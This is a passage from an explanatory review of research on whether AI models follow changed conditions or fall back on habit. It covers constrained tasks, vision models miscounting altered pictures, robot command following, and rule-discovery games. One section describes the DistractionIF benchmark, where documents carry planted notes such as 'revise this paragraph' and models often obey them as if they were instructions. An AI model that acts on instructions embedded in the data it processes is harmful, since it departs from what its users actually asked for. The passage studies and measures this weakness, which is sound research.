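| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9% | 80.1% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
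| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5% | 58.4% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Larger models generally did better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose steadily from 64.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 78.4% at 72 billion. The strongest recent models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, retained the most performance, but GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast did worse than some older open models. Qwen3-235B Instruct came second here despite ranking poorly on Inverse IFEval, so resisting a habit and performing a task well under constraints seem to be different skills.

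Constraints don't cause all of the drop. A model may only barely solve some of the problems it gets right once, and any change to the prompt could make it fail. Qi and colleagues tested this in mathematics by making the problems longer without adding constraints. Six models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of them. Adding constraints lowered the same models' scores by a further 3 to 8 points, which is a fairer estimate of the effect in mathematics. The researchers report no such control for code or for combining facts, where the drops were larger.

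The constraints are also less "self-evident" than the paper claims. A model told to write exactly 143 words has to count them, which it didn't have to do when it happened to write that many. This may be why length and keyword constraints lowered performance the most on average, and structural constraints the least.

In another test, Qi and colleagues asked eight models to include 1 to 16 specific words in their answers to mathematics problems. The models met over 94% of these requirements on average, but solved only about 84% of the problems they had solved before. They followed the new instruction at the expense of the familiar task, which is almost the reverse of falling back on a habit. Telling them to put the correct solution first and the requirements second made little difference.

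The researchers also measured how much attention the models gave to the constraints while writing. The models gave them more attention in unsuccessful attempts, especially towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to constraints could cause errors, but a model might also pay more attention to them after it has already gone wrong.

### Notes that look like commands

A model can also mistake part of its data for an instruction. For example, a report the user wants translated might include an editor's note such as "(revise this paragraph)" or a leftover label such as "Output as JSON".

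In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DistractionIF to test this. Each item has one real instruction, such as to translate or polish a text, and the text contains three misleading notes. The researchers chose the notes from more than 40 kinds and had Gemini 3 Pro work them into natural-looking documents. They put the instruction in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt, where developers set a model's general behaviour. A model passes an item only if it carries out the real instruction, ignores all three notes and keeps the right format. GPT-4o judged the answers.

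Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did worse when they answered without extended reasoning. The average pass rate was 66.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. Newer or more capable models are not always worse, though. Leading commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better, but none ignored the notes reliably.

The small model may have succeeded without understanding the difference between instructions and data. Su and colleagues think small models miss the implied requests, while larger ones recognise them and try to help. It is also surprising that such a small model could do two-thirds of the tasks, since they include translation and writing code. The judge may have accepted poor work as long as the model attempted the right task.

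Extended reasoning lowered scores in Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token, but raised scores in three models, including the largest, that use only some of their parameters for each token. Su and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of this design from that of size.

To look for a cause, they compared how probable different models found a correct answer and a distracted one. They used *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability, and calculated

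robustness margin = perplexity of the distracted answer ÷ perplexity of the correct answer

A margin of 1 means that the correct and distracted answers are equally natural to the model. The margin fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter one, so all the models favoured the correct answer, but the larger ones favoured it less. However, Qwen3-235B wrote all the distracted answers, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones. The margin may have fallen simply because Qwen3-235B's writing is more natural to the larger Qwen models.

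Su and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 similar items, rewarding it for each criterion it met. All the training items had the instruction and the text in one message. The pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% in that format, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt. Scores on IFEval and IFBench barely changed, so the model hadn't learned to ignore instructions in general. But the same procedure produced the training and test items, so the model may have learned to recognise the style of misleading note that the procedure produces. A test with notes from real documents would show how much of the improvement carries over to them.

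## Pictures and robot tasks that depart from the usual

A model can misread a sentence that describes a changed condition. Pictures avoid this problem because the question can be as simple as "How many legs does this animal have?", and the picture shows the evidence against the usual answer.

*Vision language models* accept both pictures and text. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the text. Some robots run on another kind of model that turns camera pictures and a written command into movements.

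### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, asked five leading models of the time to count things in pictures of familiar subjects with one feature changed. For the animal pictures, o4-mini listed 100 well-known species, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept one clear picture for each of 91 animals, 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They drew the altered flags and game boards with computer code. They made the altered logos with image generators, but when they asked Gemini for an Audi with five rings on its badge, it often drew the usual four.

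Every model named the subject and gave the right count for all 66 unaltered pictures. This doesn't show that they counted, since anyone who recognises a puma can say "four" without looking at its legs.

On the altered pictures, accuracy collapsed. The table gives the mean for the five models.

| Subject | Example of a change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A dog with five legs | 2.12% |
| Game boards | A Sudoku grid with an extra row | 2.26% |
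| Logos | An Adidas logo with four stripes | 6.13% |
| Flags | A national flag with a star missing | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | A starting position with one piece missing | 26.25% |

GPT-4.1 was right about 9.5% of the animals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were never right. Of the wrong answers about animals, 94.14% gave the usual number of legs. The models seem to have reverted to the usual number, although a model that counted carefully and missed one leg would also answer "four". The results for game boards are harder to interpret, because counting 18 or 20 lines on a Go board is difficult even for a model that doesn't know the usual number.

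Tests with optical illusions gave a similar result. In one well-known illusion, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles around them. In the altered version, the two circles actually differ in size. The models answered 78.02% of questions about the original illusions correctly but only 23.74% of those about the altered ones, where guessing would get 50%.

Some of these errors come from expectations set by the rest of the picture, not by training. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in a pattern of their own, with more marks in the cells towards the centre, and changed a single cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

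### Telling the model to look

Vo and colleagues told the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer "only based on what is visible in the image". Average accuracy over all seven sets of pictures (the five in the table, the illusions and the grids) rose from 17.05% to 18.92%. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised it to 19.75%.

Stronger help had more effect on at least one model. For the animals, the researchers showed two models labelled pictures of a normal animal and a five-legged one. In another version, they also said that the labels were verified and that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs.

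| Help given | GPT-4.1 correct | o4-mini correct | o4-mini gives the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.52% | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| Two labelled examples | 25.27% | 1.84% | 80.51% |
| "Verified" examples and a hint | 60.81% | 8.30% | 13.04% |

GPT-4.1 may have improved partly by elimination, since the hint rules out four, the example suggests five, and five is the right answer for three quarters of the animals. With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number but was still wrong more than nine times in ten. So it had trouble counting the legs, in addition to its habit of giving the usual number without counting.

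Cutting away the background raised average accuracy to 38.14%, a much larger gain than the general instructions gave. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, it could have done something similar itself, but it used them on only 29.66% of the questions. Its accuracy was higher when it spent longer using them.

The legs were easy to see. People counted them almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, and Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count, got 74.36% of the animals right. GPT-5 got only 4.76% right, although it scored 84.72% on the chess pieces.

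### Newer models and larger changes

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate models' bias toward the usual number from their general difficulty with counting. They built 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and a version where an image generator had changed the number of one part. The changes are often drastic, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. Most of the numbers are small, because models count large groups badly whatever the subject. People checked every pair. Each question offered four answers, including the right number and the usual one.

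The researchers tested 16 models with extended reasoning switched off, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open-weight Gemma 4 31B.

The usual number made up 77% of the wrong answers. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would choose it a third of the time, and a model that had overlooked one head out of five would answer "four" rather than "one". This result is therefore better evidence of reversion than errors on an animal with a single extra leg, where overlooking one leg also gives the usual number. The models gave the usual number in about two thirds of cases when the generator had removed something, such as one of a cat's legs, compared with 22% to 36% when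 it had added something.

The rise from 2.12% to 49.5% doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the newer test has different pictures and guessing alone would score 25% on it. The models also did much better on some subjects than others, with 82% accuracy on altered buildings but only 20% on altered insects and other crawling creatures.

People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but this slightly overstates how well people do. The score comes from a majority vote of 25 people on each picture, and all of them knew to expect oddities because they had passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were altered. Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models a similar warning, telling them that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. The models' accuracy rose to 53.8%, so the missing warning explains little of the gap.

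### Failing to see or failing to use

A model can miscount the legs in a picture because its vision encoder did not capture the extra leg, or because its language model received that information but still gave the usual number. These errors are roughly equivalent to misreading a written protocol and to reading it correctly but failing to follow it.

Vo and colleagues tested whether information about the extra leg is present inside LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's vision encoder to tell five-legged mammals from four-legged ones, and it classified 95.26% of new pictures correctly. The complete model scored 49.71% on the same choice, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.08%, so some information that distinguishes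 the pictures is still present shortly before the model produces its answer.

The classifier may not have relied entirely on legs. Gemini made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, and the classifier could have picked up traces of the editing. It also learned from 5,598 labelled pictures. The complete model wasn't very good at counting in general, and scored only 65.52% when choosing between four and five plain rectangles.

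Alzahrani and colleagues studied the same question by measuring how much attention each model gave to the counted parts of a picture, which had been marked by hand. Qwen3-VL-8B gave these parts 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, and Gemma 3 4B gave them 19.6% more.

A model might attend more because it is already on the way to the right answer, so the researchers also changed the attention directly. Normally, the share of attention that goes to a piece j of the input is e^(z_j) divided by the sum of the same expression over all pieces, where z_j is a raw score that the model computes. They altered this to

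share of j = α_j e^(z_j) ÷ Σ_k α_k e^(z_k)

with α equal to 2 or 3 for the counted parts and 1 for everything else. In some versions they set α to 0 for the rest of the picture, which hides it. They changed only the parts of each model that already attended most to the marked places.

| Change | Models | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points |
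| Warn that pictures may be altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Switch on extended reasoning | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

The attention change adds no information, so its gain suggests that the models had some evidence they weren't using. But the gain is small, even though the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model and told the model where to look. Most of the 42-point gap remains, and these experiments don't show how much of it comes from evidence the models didn't use and how much from evidence they never had. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name doesn't explain the gap, and the picture alone is enough to prompt the usual number.

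### Commands a robot can ignore

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model and fine-tune it on demonstrations, each with camera pictures, a command and the movements that carried it out. If every demonstration shows a single cup on a table and the command is always to lift it, the robot can learn to lift the cup without using the command.

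Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, designed simulated scenes in which the command is indispensable. Their 75 training tasks share just six starting scenes, four with 16 tasks each, one with seven and one with four. They measure how much a robot needs to learn from the command, on average, by

H = Σ_s (K_s ÷ K) log₂ K_s

where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total. A scene with only one task adds nothing, because the picture settles what to do. A scene with 16 tasks requires four bits of information, enough to pick one out of 16. For RoboFollow H is 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO, an established benchmark.

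The tasks cover spatial relations ("behind", "to the left of"), properties such as colour and size, routes and final orientations, and simple logic such as "not" and "if". Each has four levels:

- L0 keeps to the layouts and commands of the training data.
- L1 keeps the command but swaps the positions of objects.
- L2 keeps the layout but recombines familiar words into new commands.
- L3 changes both.

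None of the levels needs a movement that the demonstrations don't contain.

Guo and colleagues divide each task into stages and score them twice, because counting only successes would not distinguish a robot that went for the wrong block from one that dropped the right block. The *intent score* gives credit at each stage if the robot goes for the right object, place, route or branch of an "if" instruction, even if it then fumbles. The *execution score* gives credit for completing the stage. A fifth of the marks depend on the robot not starting something else afterwards.

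They fine-tuned and tested nine models. Here are the intent scores of six of them, averaged over the four kinds of task, along with the score from a run in which π0.5 received no command.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% | 36.1% |
| ACoT-VLA | 92.7% | 46.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| π0 | 93.6% | 43.5% | 26.7% | 29.8% |
| Motus | 67.7% | 29.7% | 24.1% | 25.8% |
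| GR00T N1.6 | 64.1% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 22.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| π0.5, no command | 14.9% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 12.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly learned the training tasks, so its scores on other tasks are not evidence about how it handles unfamiliar ones. The better models clearly learned to use commands, because π0.5's score on familiar tasks falls from 92.1% to 14.9% when it gets no command. But they seem to have learned each command largely as a label for a practised movement. When objects swapped places in the spatial tasks, π0 fell from 98.2% to exactly 0%, and five other models scored 0%. Guessing would score above zero, so these robots probably repeated the movements they had used in the old layout.

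Poor movement explains little of the drop. At L2, π0.5's execution score is 35.7%, just below its intent score, so once the robot had chosen the right goal, it usually managed the movement. The intent score can overstate success because it gives credit for individual stages of a task. On new commands about routes and orientations, π0.5 scored 30% for intent but completed no tasks.

### Where the command gets lost

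Guo and colleagues then tested the models' understanding by putting 20 questions about the objects, colours and positions in one scene to the vision-language part of π0.5. After fine-tuning, it answered three correctly. Even in scenes where it had answered correctly, about half the attempts still failed. The sample is too small to give that fraction much weight, but the results suggest that the robots both understand scenes poorly and sometimes fail to act on what they do understand.

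Better understanding alone didn't help. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19 of the 20 questions, so the researchers built a robot model around it. After training on that scene's 16 tasks, the robot model reached intent scores of 67.9% at L0, 6.3% at L1 and 14.8% at L3. Because fine-tuning on movements can damage a model's earlier abilities, the researchers mixed questions about pictures into the training, but the scores at L1 and L3 remained very low.

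Guo and colleagues also tried to give the command more influence by exaggerating the difference between the movement predicted with it and the one predicted without it. Even at the milder of two settings, this lowered π0.5's score on familiar tasks in the same scene from 93.6% to 55.9%. They suggest that in a scene with 16 possible tasks, a prediction without a command is little more than a guess, so the difference is mostly noise.

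More training data of the same kind brought modest gains. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised the L2 score from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five wordings of each command instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but left L2 almost unchanged. The researchers didn't try training with more varied layouts, which might be the most direct way to fix failures at L1. They also note that the developers of π0.7, a later model in the same series, report better instruction following after training on more diverse data. The results therefore describe models fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, much like the letter models trained only on two-step problems.

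A small trial with a real robot had a similar result. Guo and colleagues gave π0.5 eight commands from its training and eight new ones about the same objects, and tried each five times. It succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with the trained commands and 6 of 40 with the new ones. The researchers caution that the two sets had different mixtures of picking up and stacking. If the new set had more stacking, some of the difference could come from harder movements. The robot also failed half the time on the trained commands, so motor errors probably matter more here than in the simulation.

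### The same task in other words

New combinations of words change the robot's task. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, report a milder test that rewords instructions without changing the task. Their paper comes from the same laboratory as RoboFollow and shares two authors with it, so the two are not independent.

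Yin and Zhang trained robot models on ten household tasks, with one standard command for each, and tested them on LIBERO-Para. In this benchmark's 4,092 trials, the task, the starting positions and the criterion for success stay the same, but the command uses different words for the action, the object or both. A rewording can be as slight as "switch the stove on" for "turn on the stove", an example from a smaller set that Yin and Zhang wrote themselves. The last two columns show the results after their proposed repair.

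| Model | Standard commands | Reworded commands | Standard, repaired | Reworded, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 73.6% | 91.0% | 75.6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% | 78.0% | 49.1% |

Yin and Zhang tested whether the models had lost the meaning of the reworded commands. In the same scene, they compared the movement a model planned for a reworded command with the movements it planned for the ten standard ones. If the meaning were lost, the closest match would belong to the right task about 10% of the time. The closest match belonged to the right task in 51.6% of cases with SmolVLA, 67.5% with VLA-Adapter and 94.1% with π0.5.

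Yin and Zhang then replaced VLA-Adapter's internal numbers from the reworded command with those from the standard one, just before the last stage, which produces movements. Success rose from 60% to 96%, which shows that the last stage works on familiar input. They take this as proof that the model still represented the right task when given the reworded command. But the replacement numbers came from the standard command, so the result doesn't show that the numbers they replaced contained the same information.

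Another of their experiments is more convincing. They estimated how rewording shifts the model's internal numbers in eight of the tasks, then removed that shift in the other two. Removing it gives the model no hint of which task to do, yet success rose from 55% to 90%, or from about 11 to 18 successes in only 20 trials. This suggests that the internal numbers still contained the task, but in a form that the part producing the movements couldn't use.

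Yin and Zhang blame the way these models process the command and the changing camera picture together. Their fix adds T5, an older language model that reads the command without the picture, and retrains from scratch the part that produces movements. In VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, the original text input receives only the fixed sentence "perform the task". This step is essential, because VLA-Adapter scored only 47.3% on reworded commands when its original input still received the command alongside T5. When the two inputs were given different commands, it followed the one in the original input.

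The architecture can't be the whole explanation, though. π0.5 also processes pictures and commands together, and it lost far less from rewording than the smaller models did. The researchers credit its large and varied training data, which suggests that a developer could get similar robustness by training on such data, at greater cost. They designed the repair to avoid that cost and trained it without reworded commands.

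On a real robot with six tasks, the unrepaired VLA-Adapter never succeeded, even with the standard commands, because it made the same motion whatever the command was. The repaired version succeeded in 50% of trials with standard commands and 40% with reworded ones. All these commands ask for tasks the robot has practised, so T5 only has to place a new wording close to an old one. RoboFollow's new combinations are harder in this respect because no practised command has the same meaning.

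## Guessing a hidden rule by testing examples

In the tests with pictures and robots, the experimenters decided what the model saw, but a scientist also has to choose which evidence to collect. Psychologists have studied this choice since 1960 with a simple number game, and researchers now give versions of it to language models.

### Three numbers

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a simple rule. The rule, which he kept hidden, was "three numbers in increasing order". To find it, each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they could continue, up to a total of 45 minutes.

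Suppose a student suspects that the rule is "add two each time" and tries 8-10-12. The answer is yes, but it would be yes for any increasing numbers too. Like the lake test that clean water also passes, this one doesn't help the student decide between these hypotheses. (It does rule out some others, such as "numbers that add up to 12", which one student announced.)

A much better test is 1-2-5. If the rule were "add two", the answer would be no. Wason would have said yes, which rules out "add two" at once. The set 6-4-2 doesn't fit the student's guess either, but it also doesn't fit Wason's rule, so the answer is no, just as "add two" predicts. A test therefore refutes a guess that is too narrow only if it fits the rule but not the guess.

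Two of Wason's students both began with 8-10-12, 14-16-18 and 20-22-24. One then tried 1-3-5 and announced that the rule was that each number is two more than the last. The other tried sets such as 1-2-3, 3-2-1 and 2-4-8, and got the rule right on the first attempt. The first student showed what psychologists now call *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief rather than evidence that could refute it.

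Six students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one announced nothing. On average, the six tried eight sets before announcing a rule and the 22 tried fewer than four. Some students who learned that their rule was wrong then announced the same rule in different words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people explain a spell's failure by assuming they mispronounced it.

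### When a confirming test can refute

Testing examples that fit a guess is not always a mistake. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, build on a 1987 analysis by the psychologists Klayman and Ha, who showed that the best test depends on how the guess relates to the rule. For Wason's rule, it works like this:

| Guess | Relation to "increasing order" | Tests that refute the guess |
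|---|---|---|
| Add two each time | Too narrow | 1-2-5 breaks the guess but fits the rule |
| Any three different numbers | Too broad | 5-3-1 fits the guess but breaks the rule |
| All even numbers | Partly overlaps | Either 1-2-5 or 6-4-2 |

In Wason's game, the first example, 2-4-6, leads players to guess rules that are too narrow, so confirming tests, which try examples that fit the guess, are nearly useless. If a guess is too broad, however, only a confirming test can show that it is wrong.

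### An early test on lists of numbers

*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment from January 2025, tested 11 models that are now well out of date. It used ten rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". For each rule, the model saw three lists that fitted it, then proposed five lists per round for up to 19 rounds before giving one final answer.

The models solved 11% of the rules on average. Four models solved none, five solved one, o1-preview solved three, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet solved four. Sonnet solved three in each of two reruns. The experimenters had developed their prompt mostly with Sonnet, which may have helped it.

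The prompt told the models to avoid confirmation bias, and its last instruction reminded them that good scientists think hard about how to falsify their hypotheses. The models often didn't try to falsify theirs. When a result contradicted a hypothesis, some kept the hypothesis and added exceptions.

In one published transcript, o1-preview had a different problem. It tried to refute its guesses, but it didn't test enough lists that fit its final guess. The rule was that the number of items in the list must be prime, and o1-preview's examples had five, three and seven items. The model dropped its first guess after two results contradicted it, then tried lists with negative numbers, decimals, repeated numbers and no items. It concluded that a list needs at least two whole numbers. By then it had tested lists of zero, one, two and three items, but not four. A list of four whole numbers fits this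 guess but breaks the rule, so testing one would have shown that the guess was too broad.

Ten rules with one conversation each is a very small sample. In about a quarter of cases, mainly with smaller models, the output was not in the required format, so the low scores partly reflect formatting errors. Some rules may also have been familiar to the models. One was a variant of the hailstone sequence, a well-known number puzzle, and the models did better on it than the experimenters had expected.

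The *Numberwang* post misdates Wason's paper to 2019 and says that only about 20% of people solved his task. That figure counts only the students whose first announced rule was correct, and 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule. First announcements are still the fairer comparison, because the models could give only one final answer. But the students were tested on a single rule, which the *Numberwang* experimenters rated the easiest of their ten, and they started from a misleading example.

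The experimenters planned a larger study with invented worlds, so that the models couldn't have seen the rules in training. A world might contain objects called zorples, each with a numerical property called zibblosity. The model would have to request experiments from an automated laboratory assistant to discover that "splorficating" a zorple doubles its zibblosity. The program would generate all the names and causal laws at random. It's unclear whether the team ever published results. eggsyntax (2024) describes the public code, *zorple-science*, as very much a work in progress. It includes no results, and as of April 2025 it had last been updated in February.

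### Telling models to look for refutation

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a larger experiment that stays closer to Wason's. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four rules, including the hidden one. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, the middle number is the largest, their signs are mixed, and at least one is a multiple of 3. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess and then tests one set of three numbers. It gets no feedback on its guesses and wins if any of them was right. This scoring is lenient, because a model that finds the rule and then abandons it still wins.

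The researchers tested eight models on 80 games each. They ran three Qwen3 models with extended reasoning both on and off, which is why the paper's total is eleven. With a prompt based on Wason's instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To measure confirmation bias, Jhaveri and colleagues had a language model turn each guess into a short program, which they ran on the next set of numbers to see whether it fitted the guess. They report r, the number of tests that broke the current guess divided by the number that fitted it. The share of tests that broke the guess is then

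share = r ÷ (1 + r)

They also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. With *Think in Opposites*, the model has to pick one feature of the previous example and try numbers that are opposite in that respect. If these still fit the rule, the feature probably doesn't matter. With *Dual-Goal*, sets of numbers that fit the rule are called DAX and all others MED, and the model has to find a rule for each. Testing a set that doesn't fit the DAX guess is then a confirming test of the MED guess, so a model that tends to run confirming tests may still try such sets.

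These are the results for the models with extended reasoning:

| Model | Won, plain prompt | Won, Opposites | Won, Dual-Goal | Tests breaking the guess, plain | Same, Opposites | Same, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 13% | 26% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 12% | 35% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 24% | 32% | 38% |
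| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 40% | 43% | 43% |

With either instruction, the average success rate rose from 42% to about 56%. All six models improved with each instruction, though Gemini's improvement was only four games. Without extended reasoning, the results were mixed. Think in Opposites helped a little on average, while Dual-Goal cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10%.

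Breaking the guess more often doesn't fully explain the gains. With Think in Opposites, QwQ-32B's win rate rose 9 points, although the share of its tests that broke its guess stayed at 27%. The instruction also covers what to conclude from each result, which may have helped by itself. Qwen3-32B won more games with reasoning on, even though only 12% of its tests broke its guess, compared with about a third with reasoning off. A model can break its own guess by accident, so a high share doesn't prove that it was trying to refute the guess.

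The benefit also depended on the type of rule. With Dual-Goal, QwQ-32B's success rose from 7% to 73% on rules about signs, such as "all positive" (15 games), but fell from 76% to 52% on rules about number properties, such as "all prime" (25 games). These samples are small, but three other models also did worse on number properties with Dual-Goal.

These instructions worked, while the warnings in *Numberwang* often failed, perhaps because the instructions were easier to follow. Think in Opposites gives the model a procedure for choosing the next test, while "Avoid confirmation bias" leaves it to work out what to do. The two experiments also used different models and rules, which may explain some of the difference.

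### Training the habit

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to test this way without the instruction. They collected 72,000 test turns, including the reasoning, that a Qwen3 model had written when given the Think in Opposites instruction. They replaced the instruction with the plain prompt and fine-tuned models to write the same turns. On rules that weren't in the training set, the trained models did about as well as untrained models given the instruction. Training Qwen3-8B on turns from the larger Qwen3-32B nearly tripled its success rate.

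The researchers used the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes, to see whether the habit carried over to another kind of problem. Some objects in a room are "blickets", which switch on a machine according to a hidden rule, such as "all the blickets must be on the machine". The model places objects on the machine, sees whether it switches on, and has to identify both the blickets and the rule.

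The models trained on number rules did better on this task than untrained models, but worse than untrained models given a version of the Think in Opposites instruction written for it. That instruction raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%, but QwQ-32B's only from 80% to 82%. Training on number rules still transferred more broadly than the training of the letter models, which failed at one operation after training on two. The Qwen models learned from written reasoning about how to choose a test, which could apply to objects as well as numbers.

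The researchers also gave the trained models competition mathematics problems and allowed up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. On AIME 2025, the trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original model. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance. These totals alone don't show how much of the gain came from better revision, because they include problems solved at the first attempt.

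### Hidden categories

Language models have very probably read about Wason's task, so Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words. In one game, the model sees the names of a bat, a skimmer and a tarsier. All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is the broader category "animal". On each turn, the model proposes three more items, states its hypothesis and learns whether all three items fit the rule. It can announce an answer at any time and continue after a wrong one, up to a limit of 20 turns.

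Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. Models without extended reasoning won between 33% and 41%, but two small reasoning models did worse, including GPT-5-Nano, which won 12%. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Negative tests, which try items outside the current guess, work better in these games because the first examples suggest categories that are too narrow. In one game the examples were all sense organs, and GPT-5.2-Chat wrongly guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors". It then tried heart, kidney and lung, learned that they fitted the rule, and correctly answered "anatomical body parts".

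Confirming tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. A second copy of each model judged whether a test was meant to confirm or refute, so these figures partly depend on how well each model judges its own tests.

A negative test refutes a guess only if the result contradicts it, so the researchers also counted the tests that refuted a wrong guess. GPT-5-Mini classified the guesses for every player. The share of such tests was 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18% for Llama 4 Maverick. Across the 12 models, those that used fewer confirming tests refuted more of their guesses and won more games.

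The same pattern appears within a single model's games: GPT-5.2-Chat used confirming tests 20% of the time in games it won and 50% in games it lost. But harder games could cause both more confirming tests and more losses. When the rule was "artifact", meaning a man-made object, models used the most confirming tests, and most models won no more than 30% of the games. The prompt never told the models to try to refute their guesses, and the researchers trained no models, so only Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of encouraging refutation.

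A player can also run a good test and misread the result. GPT-5.2-Chat lost one "artifact" game even though nine of its 14 tests were negative. Partway through, it guessed that the words had to contain the letter "o" and tested "chair", "car" and "computer". All three fitted the hidden rule, which refuted the guess because "chair" and "car" have no "o". But the model wrote that all three words contained the letter and gave the guess as its answer. AI agents also neglect evidence when they work on real research data, where such mistakes are harder to spot.

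## Finding altered physical laws by experiment

An experiment on a physical law gives a number, which carries more information than the yes or no that each test gets in Wason's game, but may be slightly wrong. If a simulation followed the real law of gravity, a model could name the law from memory, and nobody could tell whether it had used its measurements. Researchers therefore simulate worlds with altered laws, where the remembered formula gives wrong predictions and the model has to measure.

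### Measurements that separate two laws

Suppose the force between two objects is k ÷ rⁿ, where r is the distance between them and k is a constant. In ordinary gravity n is 2, so doubling the distance leaves 2⁻², or 0.25, of the force. If n is 1.5 in the altered world, doubling the distance leaves 0.354. An investigator who measures the forces F₁ and F₂ at distances r₁ and r₂ can calculate the exponent:

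n = −log(F₂ ÷ F₁) ÷ log(r₂ ÷ r₁)

The two distances have to be far enough apart for the instrument to distinguish between possible values of n. Increasing the distance from 1 to 1.1 leaves 0.826 of the force if n is 2 and 0.867 if n is 1.5, and an instrument that can be off by 5% can't reliably tell these apart. Increasing it from 1 to 10 leaves 0.010 or 0.032, which the same instrument can easily tell apart.

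Two measurements always give some exponent, even if the law isn't a power law. A *screened* force, for example, fades exponentially with distance. The table compares one such force, e^(−r/2) ÷ r, with two power laws, all scaled to equal 1 at distance 1.

| Distance | 1 ÷ r² | 1 ÷ r^1.5 | Screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.563 | 1.398 | 1.381 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.640 | 0.716 | 0.706 |
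| 2 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.004 |

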